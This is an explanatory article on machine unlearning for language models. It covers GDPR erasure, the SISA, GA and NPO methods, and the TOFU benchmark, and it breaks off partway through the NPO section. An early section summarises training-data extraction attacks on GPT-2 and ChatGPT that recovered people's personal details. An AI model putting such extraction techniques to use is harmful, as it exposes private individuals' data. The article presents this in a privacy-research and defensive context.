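# Machine unlearning by GA, NPO, RMU and ROME, and why the removal of personal data is hard to verify

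## The problem of removing one person's data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in certain cases, to have an organisation erase their personal data. An organisation can do this in a database by finding the person's record and deleting it, but a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, has no such record. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and each page of training text slightly changed many of them.

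A developer can always train a new model without the person's data, but retraining a large model costs too much to do for every removal request. Four cheaper methods alter the trained model instead: gradient ascent (GA), negative preference optimisation (NPO), representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and rank-one model editing (ROME). None of them comes with a proof that the data is gone, so a developer who uses one needs another way to show that it worked.

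### How text gets into the weights

Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Write the tokens of a document as $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the weights as $\theta$, and the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after everything preceding it as $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. Training lowers the loss

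$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. For each batch of documents the training software computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. Then it takes the next batch.

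Suppose one of the documents is a web page with the (invented) line "Ana Ruiz, telephone 555 0142". The training step for that page makes "555" slightly more probable after "Ana Ruiz, telephone" by adjusting weights that the model also uses for spelling, grammar and other people's telephone numbers. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction under the GDPR, describes such information as implicit in the model's parameters (its weights), with no explicit copy anywhere.

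A developer also cannot undo that one step afterwards. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that every update starts from the weights that all the earlier updates produced, so whatever the model learned after the Ruiz page depends on that page to some degree. Training is also random. The software shuffles the documents, and parallel processors finish in no fixed order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. To subtract one page's contribution, a developer would have to know what it was, and Grasshoff and colleagues still list measuring a single example's influence as an open problem.

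### Memorisation and extraction

Memorisation is the storage of training text or facts in a model's weights in a form that someone can later retrieve, and retrieving them is called extraction. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defines a string as extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some opening text, and later work builds on this definition. The paper focuses mainly on strings that occur in very few training documents. A model that can spell a common word has also memorised it in a sense, but learning a spelling from thousands of pages doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

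Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, could reproduce some of that text word for word. They had the model generate a large quantity of text, ranked the samples by how suspiciously high a probability the model assigned them, and picked out 1,800 candidates. Over 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number, all accurate. The person had put those details online as the contact for a software project, and they appeared in only a few documents. Before that paper, many researchers assumed that large models memorised almost nothing about individual documents. They reasoned that a model that had memorised its training text should predict it much better than unseen text, and large models did not. GPT-2's loss, for example, was only about 10% lower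 on training text than on other text. But that figure is an average, which can hide the memorisation of individual documents.

GPT-2 is small by later standards, and the same study found that larger models were more vulnerable. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports an attack on ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers spent 200 US dollars on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, including personal information about dozens of people.

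Some of the telephone numbers that chatbots give out are not stored in their weights. Between August and October 2026, a Spanish engineer received at least eight calls and messages meant for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, traced most of those whose origin he could confirm to Google's Gemini Flash, which had given out the engineer's private number as the business's own, and one to ChatGPT. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), a summary of the Spanish coverage, Google suggested that the model had made the number up, while the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thought it might have been on commercial pages in the training data. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes testing several chatbots on himself. ChatGPT gave him his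 own former number and address, which it had apparently found by searching the web, in a PDF of an old records request. Because unlearning acts on the weights, it would not have helped Novak as long as the PDF stayed online, and if the engineer's number was a chance invention, there was no training example to unlearn.

### What a successful removal would look like

Stating the goal of unlearning requires four terms. The *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* contains the examples on which the model should behave as before. The *original model*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in formulas, is the model before unlearning. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch without the forget set, and researchers use it as the standard for judging unlearning.

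*SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines unlearning as the search for a model whose output probabilities $p_u$ are as close as possible to $p^*$, the output probabilities of the retrained model. This definition requires both forgetting and retention, since the retrained model lacks the forget set but still has everything else. Answering every question about Ana Ruiz with gibberish doesn't meet it, even if that looks like success. The gibberish moves the model away from the original but no closer to the retrained model, which would answer questions about her as it would about any stranger.

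Because training is random, there is no single retrained model. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions, meaning which models a procedure might produce and how likely each one is. A procedure achieves *exact unlearning* if its results have the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. Training can produce different weights from the same data or the same weights from different data, so comparing the weights of two models cannot show whether a procedure meets this condition.

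Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model, does not meet the condition because its limit is small but never zero. If the limit were zero, the model could not learn from its data at all.

### Exact unlearning: retraining and SISA

The simplest exact method is to delete the model, remove the forget set from the training data and train again. Shrishak, in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report submitted to the European Data Protection Board in March 2024, judges that this implements the right to erasure effectively and works well for small models. Larger models are very expensive to train. The French data protection authority, CNIL, writes in guidance quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues that "the retraining of the models comes at a very high cost". Leaving out one page in a billion does not reduce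 that cost, so each request requires a full training run unless the developer handles requests in batches. Retraining also requires the original training data, which a company that has adapted somebody else's model often does not have.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the training data into shards, with each example in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so an example can influence only the model for its own shard. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. When a removal request arrives, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold the example, goes back to the copy saved just before that slice, and retrains that model from there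 without the example. To answer a query, the system combines the predictions of all the models, in the simplest case by majority vote.

This is exact, because the retrained part never meets the deleted example and the other parts never did. For a single request with $S$ shards of $R$ slices each, the best possible saving is a factor of $(R+1)S/2$, which comes to 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. The savings in the experiments, which used that arrangement and handled several requests, were far smaller:

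| Dataset | Removal requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (images of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Several requests usually fall in several shards, and each affected shard must be retrained. Once there are three times as many requests as shards, sharding no longer reduces the amount of retraining. The heavy accuracy loss on ImageNet occurs because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which is too little for a hard task. Starting from models already trained on other data (transfer learning) reduced that loss to about 2 points, but the scheme does not cover any personal data in the earlier training.

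All of these experiments were on classifiers, models that choose one label from a list. SISA is less suited to language models. A language model's abilities depend on training one network on an enormous amount of text. Twenty networks trained on a twentieth of the text each would be weaker, and all of them would have to run for every answer. A majority vote works for labels but has no obvious equivalent for paragraphs. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which applied SISA to models that estimate query results and generate data, had to replace the vote with other ways of combining outputs. One person's details may also appear on many pages in many shards. And a developer has to set SISA up before training, so it can't be used on a large model that already exists.

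### Approximate unlearning and the four methods

*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the weights of a trained model with the aim of making it resemble a retrained one. The computation required typically grows with the size of the forget set rather than the whole training set, so for a language model it can mean a few updates instead of a complete training run. However, nothing in the procedure ensures that the result matches a retrained model, so the evidence of removal has to come from tests on the finished model. With retraining or SISA, a true account of what the developer did is itself the evidence.

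GA, NPO, RMU and ROME are all approximate methods. They all change the model's weights, but they target different things, one of which is the model's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a token on the way to a prediction.

| Method | What it changes | How | What its designers built it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | output probabilities | runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that its text becomes less probable | privacy |
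| NPO | output probabilities | does the same, with a brake that takes hold as the text becomes improbable | the same end as GA, with less damage to the model |
| RMU | activations | pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction | suppressing hazardous knowledge, such as help with weapons |
| ROME | one weight matrix | writes a new association into a single layer | correcting facts |

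Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed GA for language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* to handle requests from people exercising their right to be forgotten. They argued that the existing defences, cleaning the data before training or training with differential privacy, required retraining the model for each request.

RMU and ROME were designed for purposes other than privacy, so success means something different for them. A developer who uses RMU to keep a model from helping with a weapon needs to prevent users from getting the answers, but may not care whether traces of the knowledge remain in the model. A developer who uses ROME to correct a fact needs the model to give the new answer. Neither needs a model that resembles one never trained on the data, which is the goal when removing personal data. Ren and colleagues make a related distinction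 between methods that aim to remove knowledge, including GA and NPO, and methods that aim to suppress its expression, including RMU. These categories are based on what the methods are designed to do, and experiments are needed to show whether GA and NPO actually remove knowledge.

### TOFU, a benchmark with invented people

Unlearning is hard to test on real people's data because nobody can say exactly where a person appears in trillions of tokens of web text, and retraining a large model just for comparison is too expensive. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using fictitious people. The researchers had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, or 4,000 pairs in all. One question asks which genre the author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in (historical fiction). The profiles in an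 early version were too similar, with most birth years in the 1970s and many book titles containing "echoes" or "whispers", so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' professions and other attributes in advance.

They then fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the full set; fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller body of text. On a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, Llama-2-7B rose from 0.36 to 0.98 and Phi-1.5 from 0.44 to 0.87. The fine-tuned model plays the part of the original model, and the task is to make it forget some of the authors:

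| Share to forget | Authors in the forget set | Question-answer pairs to forget | Pairs in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 3,960 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 3,600 |

The comparison model takes little compute to make. The authors are fictitious, so the base model's training data contains nothing about them, and a developer only has to fine-tune the base model on the retain set to get a model with no exposure to the forget set. Maini and colleagues call this the "retain model"; it is the retrained model defined above. They report two scores. Forget quality measures how closely an unlearned model's answers on the forget set resemble the retrained model's. Model utility measures how well the unlearned model still does on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general facts about the world.

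TOFU's setting imitates a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, but it is easier than a real case in at least two ways. The model learns about the invented authors in one short, late round of fine-tuning, five passes over a small dataset, whereas a real person's page usually appears somewhere in the middle of the main training run and is followed by much more training. TOFU also gives the developer the exact forget set and retain set. Someone answering a real erasure request would first have to find every passage about the person in the training data, a problem that Maini and colleagues expressly leave aside.

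## Gradient ascent (GA)

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training on the forget set with the sign of the loss reversed. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and GA raises it, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

averaged over the documents in the forget set. At each step the software computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on a batch of these documents, as in training, but moves the weights along it instead of against it:

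$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Plain GA needs neither a retain set nor a retrained model, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can run it by flipping the sign of the loss.

### One step on one token

To predict the next token, a model computes a score $z_j$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. If $c$ is the token that actually comes next, its loss is $-\log p_c$, and differentiating gives

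$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c} = -(1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq c).$$

Training therefore pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to $1 - p_c$, and GA pushes it down by the same amount. Take the invented line "Ana Ruiz, telephone 555 0142" and the token "555":

| Probability of "555" | Loss | Size of the push on its score |
|---|---|---|
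| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

Training moves the model up this table, and the push weakens as the model learns the token. GA moves the model down the table, so the push gets stronger. By the time the probability of "555" has fallen to 0.01 and the model has practically stopped producing it, GA is pushing almost ten times as hard as it did at the start.

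The loss also has no upper bound. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can always raise it further by lowering the correct token's score or raising the scores of other tokens. In the second formula above, each wrong token's score rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so most of the increase goes to the wrong token that is already most likely.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute GA's excesses to a factor of $1/p$ in its gradient, which grows as the token's probability $p$ falls. Most of that growth cancels in the gradient with respect to the token's own score, because a very small probability also changes very little when the score changes. The remaining factor, $1 - p$, approaches 1 as $p$ falls, so this gradient does not fade.

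### The first tests on language models

Jang and colleagues tested GA on GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo is a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. The forget sets came from a public list of 15,000 Pile passages, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract. In the main experiment, the researchers drew 32 passages at random, ran GA until the model met their criterion for forgetting, and repeated this with five different draws.

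The criterion rests on two measures. Memorisation accuracy (MA) is the share of positions in a passage of $T$ tokens at which the model's top choice, given the true text so far, is the true next token:

$$\text{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) = x_t\}.$$

For extraction likelihood (EL), the researchers give the model the opening of the passage and let it write the rest. They then count what share of the $n$-token runs in its output also occur in the true remainder, and average over all the places where the opening could end:

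$$\text{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \text{OVERLAP}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\, x_{\geq t}\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation, and Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10. A passage counts as forgotten once its EL and MA are both no higher than their averages on 10,000 passages that the model never trained on. For the 1.3B model, these thresholds are 5.68% for EL and 33.27% for MA. The MA threshold is this high because a model predicts about a third of the next tokens correctly even on unfamiliar text.

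| Model | EL before and after | MA before and after | Mean accuracy on nine benchmarks | Score on four dialogue tasks | Passes over the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

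The largest model forgot fastest and lost the least performance, using about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining would need. Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The smallest model scored 37.6% on Lambada, a word-prediction test, before unlearning, and between 2.6% and 45.6% afterward across five runs. The unlearned models also predicted ordinary text less well than before. Jang and colleagues suspect that GA flattens the model's probabilities but mostly leaves its top choice in place, and a benchmark that scores only the top choice cannot detect that flattening.

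Forgetting more passages at once did more damage. Unlearning 128 passages together lowered the 2.7B model's mean benchmark accuracy from 52.3% to between 34.8% and 50.2% across five runs. When the researchers split 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, the models lost almost no performance. The earlier groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones needed only one or two passes over the text. The researchers guess that the passages resemble each other, so forgetting some helps the models forget the rest.

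In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) found that applying GA to one example in a translation model also unlearned similar examples in the training data. Applying GA to one example at a time would let a developer handle erasure requests as they arrive, but it can also remove text that nobody asked to remove.

### What the criterion for forgetting leaves out

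Jang and colleagues' two measures start from the exact text of a known passage and use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Suppose GA moves "555" from first to second place after "Ana Ruiz, telephone". Under MA, the token then counts as gone, although a chatbot that samples from its probabilities would still sometimes produce it. Neither measure tests whether the model would give the number when asked "What is Ana Ruiz's number?" or when prompted with a differently worded page.

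Another gap is that a telephone number may be shorter than the ten-token window, so the model could write it correctly in the middle of other words without raising EL. For groups of passages, the researchers also compared the group's average with the threshold, so one passage in a group of 32 could remain extractable while the group passed.

The criterion has no lower limit either. In one run on the 2.7B model with a single passage, MA fell to 3.0%, while the average for unseen text was 34.02%. A retrained model would probably have scored near that average, so the run overshot. A score that far below normal could itself be a sign that the passage was once in the training data.

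The overshoot can show in the output. The researchers gave the 1.3B model the first 100 tokens of a list of a publisher's office addresses. Before unlearning, the model completed the list. Afterwards, only about 3% of the continuation matched, and the text soon broke down into phrases such as "Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." A model that had never been trained on the list would more likely have produced plausible but wrong addresses.

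Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds depend on which unseen passages they chose, and that real extraction attacks may be more complicated than varying the length of the opening given to the model. Their results are good evidence that GA can stop a model from reciting a known string, but little evidence of whether the model has lost the facts in it.

### Catastrophic collapse and the stopping problem

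When GA runs for too long, the model's utility quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named this *catastrophic collapse* in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They ran GA on the TOFU benchmark with Llama-2-7B-chat and scored the model after every step in the task of forgetting 1% of the authors. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically.

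Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from the retrained model's, and Zhang and colleagues take a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The retrained model answers questions about an unknown author in fluent, wrong sentences. GA first moves the model towards that behaviour and then past it, so forget quality falls together with utility. When Zhang and colleagues tried to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, GA's forget quality never reached 0.05.

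They attribute the collapse to the push that does not fade. On an example that the model has already forgotten, each GA step still moves the weights by a roughly constant amount, so in a simple classifier the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps. (NPO, which they designed as a remedy, diverges far more slowly.)

Stopping in time would avoid the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues could locate the sixth step only because they had a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who had one would not need GA. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best stopping point varies from case to case with no recognisable pattern, and Baluta and colleagues note that there is no accepted rule for the number of steps. Jang and colleagues' thresholds do provide a stopping rule that needs no retrained model, but they cover only verbatim text. In Jang and colleagues'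 tests, the model forgot faster at higher learning rates but was damaged, and at lower rates it did not reach the thresholds within ten passes.

The range of usable GA strengths can be narrow. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tests GA at four strengths on Qwen-7B, a more recent model. At the weakest, the model still leaked planted strings at a rate of about 0.87. At the next, four times as strong, it produced no leaks and no correct answers on any of the 360 test questions. This sudden change is consistent with how the gradient on a single token behaves: it starts small on well-memorised text and grows as the model forgets. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that GA destroyed utility within tens of steps on current models.

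Researchers can miss this problem if they choose the best run afterwards. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) unlearned images from small image classifiers and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings of GA either changed little or broke the model. When the forget set was ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but finding them meant using the final score to choose the learning rate and stopping point, and a developer answering an erasure request does not have that score.

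### Why reversing the training does not restore the earlier weights

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that GA is not an inverse of training, because the result of training depends on the path the weights took. GA is usually justified as approximately reversing the earlier descent by increasing the loss on the forget set. But it computes its gradient at the final weights, not at the weights the model had when it was trained on the Ruiz page.

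GA misses the retrained model even where the path makes no difference. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, start from a linear model with a loss that has a single lowest point, which training has reached. Removing the forget set moves that lowest point to approximately

$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} \approx \theta + H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta),$$

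where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the total loss on the forget set and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. $H$ records how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shortens the step in directions that would spoil many other predictions and lengthens it where little else depends on the weights. Plain GA replaces $H^{-1}$ with the single number $\eta$. It has the right gradient but ignores what the rest of the data needs.

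The aim of raising the loss is also questionable. If a developer removes randomly chosen examples and retrains, those examples become ordinary unseen data, and the retrained model should do as well on them as on any test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues put a bound on the difference between the two accuracies:

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2},$$

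where $|F|$ is the size of the forget set. With 1,000 removed examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is under 1.4%. A method that keeps lowering accuracy on those examples moves away from the retrained model. In a simplified logistic regression the researchers also show that, when forget and retain examples share features, ascent combined with descent on the retain set can move the model in the opposite direction from retraining, so that leaving the original model alone would have been better.

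Those results concern classifiers, but Baluta and colleagues saw a related effect in a 220-million-parameter translation model. Unlearning examples unlike the rest of the training data took more steps but hardly affected translation quality, while unlearning typical examples reduced it quickly. A page of personal data contains both kinds of text, such as an arbitrary telephone number among sentences like millions of others, and GA lowers the probability of every token on the page.

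### Retain loss, KL penalty and weighted GA

The most common repair adds ordinary training on the retain set. In the version that Maini and colleagues call gradient difference, the software draws one retain example for each forget example and minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}(\text{forget set}) + \mathcal{L}(\text{retain set}).$$

Another version replaces the second term with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the model's predictions on retain examples close to the original model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

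Adding a retain loss or a KL penalty to GA helps but does not solve the problem. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, but the forget term can fall without limit, so training can always lower the sum by reducing the forget term further. Zhang and colleagues found that GA with a retain loss also peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed. After two passes with the KL penalty, Maini and colleagues' model answered a question about an invented author's future with "a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". When they used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors, performance fell sharply on the remaining ones, who were most like the forget set, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

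*Explainable LLM Unlearning through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures on questions about hazardous biology, where gradient difference also erased harmless knowledge and produced strings of meaningless characters.

Wang and colleagues change the forget term itself. Their weighted GA (WGA) multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^\alpha$. Holding that weight fixed within each step gives a push of $p^\alpha(1-p)$ on the token's score. With $\alpha = 5$, one of the values they used, the push is about 0.06 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.0000000001 at 0.01. Each token in effect stops by itself once the model has forgotten it. They compared the two methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, adding a KL penalty to both:

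| Share to forget | Utility before | Utility after GA | Utility after WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

WGA prevented the collapse, and the model could no longer reproduce most of the forget-set answers. But for the 5% and 10% tasks its forget quality was below one in a million, which means the test clearly distinguished the resulting model from a retrained one. Wang and colleagues still recommend WGA as a default because they aim to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible rather than imitate retraining, but such removal is only part of the goal of an erasure request.

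Other fixes adjust the same balance. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) puts the most weight on tokens with a moderate loss. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) mixes in training on safe answers. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set.

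### Whether unlearning needs ascent at all

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, replace ascent with its opposite. They train the original model to memorise the forget set even better, with a KL penalty to hold its other predictions steady, and then move the original weights in the reverse direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{memorised}}).$$

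The training stage cannot diverge, because a memorisation loss has a minimum value. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the best version reached a forget quality of 0.068, just above the 0.05 threshold, against 0.014 for GA, with slightly higher utility. The developer still has to choose the strength, $\alpha$. Forget quality rose as $\alpha$ went from 0.5 to 4, then fell by half at 8. Utility barely changed, so choosing $\alpha$ is less risky than choosing GA's stopping point, but finding the best value again requires a retrained model.

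Other recent methods keep gradient ascent but correct it or combine it with other training. McKinney and colleagues restore an approximation of $H^{-1}$ to the ascent step. On TOFU, a single corrected step gave a better combination of forget quality and utility than earlier methods. For neural networks, however, the derivation only motivates the method, and they offer no formal guarantee. Liao and colleagues train the model to give reasoned refusals and add a GA-based loss because they find that it makes the removal more thorough.

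Yin and colleagues give a reason for keeping some of GA's persistence. They tested fourteen later unlearning methods on models of three sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the method stopped while the model still favoured the forgotten answers more than a retrained model would, in many cases because the push against those answers had faded too early. Their own method keeps pushing against a token according to how far its lead over the strongest rival token exceeds its lead in a retrained model. The main version thus gives ascent a target, which GA lacks, but needs a retrained model to set it, while a second version works without a retrained model.

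## Negative preference optimisation (NPO)

Like GA, NPO lowers the probability of the forget set, but each example contributes smaller updates as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to prevent GA's catastrophic collapse, and took this weakening of the updates from a method for training chatbots on human preferences.

### From preference training to the NPO loss

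Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: an answer $y_w$ that people preferred and an answer $y_l$ that they rejected. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

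averaged over the pairs. Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable, or the rejected one less probable, than it was in the original model.

A forget set contains only answers to reject. It may hold the question "What is Ana Ruiz's number?" with the true answer, but nothing that the model should say instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer. Let

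$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

be the answer's probability now divided by its probability in the original model. Since $\sigma(-\beta \log r) = 1/(1 + r^\beta)$, the remaining loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + r^\beta\right),$$

averaged over the forget set. As $r$ approaches 0, this loss also approaches 0 and can fall no further, whereas GA's loss has no floor.

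GA is the limiting case of NPO as $\beta$ goes to 0. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta$ is approximately $1 + \beta \log r$, so $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ is approximately $\log 2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \log r$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Only the middle term depends on the weights being trained, and its average over the forget set is the GA loss.

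### The fading weight

Differentiating the NPO loss gives GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in preference training, the weight falls as follows:

| Change in the answer since unlearning began | $r$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
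| 10 times less likely | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 100 times less likely | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| each of 20 tokens about 3 times less likely | $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 |
| each of 20 tokens 10 times less likely | $10^{-20}$ | 0.02 |

Under GA, $W$ stays at 1 in every row. NPO also starts at $W = 1$, so its first step is identical to GA's, and its updates shrink substantially only after the answer has become much less likely. This happens later for short answers. If an answer has three tokens and each becomes ten times less likely, $W$ is still 0.67.

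Zhang and colleagues prove how much this slows the drift away from the original model, though only for logistic regression, a simple two-label classifier. The theorem assumes there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples hardly overlap. Drift here means how far the classifier's scores on the forget examples have moved after $t$ steps. With $n$ forget examples and learning rate $\eta$, the drift under GA lies between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt{n}$. Under NPO it grows only as fast as $\sqrt{n}\,\log(1 + C\eta t/n)$, where $C$ is a constant.

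A rough calculation for one example shows where the logarithm comes from. Once $r$ is small, $W$ is about $2r^\beta$, so $\log r$ falls at a rate proportional to $r^\beta$. It follows that $r^\beta$ shrinks like $1/t$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, $r$ shrinks like $1/t^{10}$. If both methods have brought $r$ down to $10^{-20}$ and training continues until the total number of steps is ten times larger, NPO reaches about $10^{-30}$ and GA about $10^{-200}$.

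Language models are far from this setting because their forget examples share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so a step on one example changes the predictions for all the others. The theorem also doesn't cover utility, so experiments are needed to test whether slower drift preserves a language model's other capabilities.

### Results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat in three variants: alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL penalty on the retain set. They compared these with the matching variants of GA, with DPO using "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and with several other methods. They ran each method for ten epochs on the forget set and repeated every run with five random seeds. As before, they counted a forget quality above 0.05 as a pass.

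| Share to forget | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1% | all three NPO variants passed with near-perfect forget quality, as did some other methods |
| 5% | only NPO variants passed |
| 10% | NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass and largely keep its utility |
| 20% and 30% | only NPO with a retain loss passed |
| 50% | NPO with a retain loss scored about 0.001, and passed after the researchers raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 |
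| 90% | NPO passed with a retain-loss weight of 12 |

For the first three rows, the researchers scored each method after the pass at which its forget quality peaked. This favours GA more than NPO, whose forget quality levelled off. When the model had to forget more than 10% of authors, they still measured forget quality on the standard 10%, so those results are based on a sample of what the model was supposed to forget.

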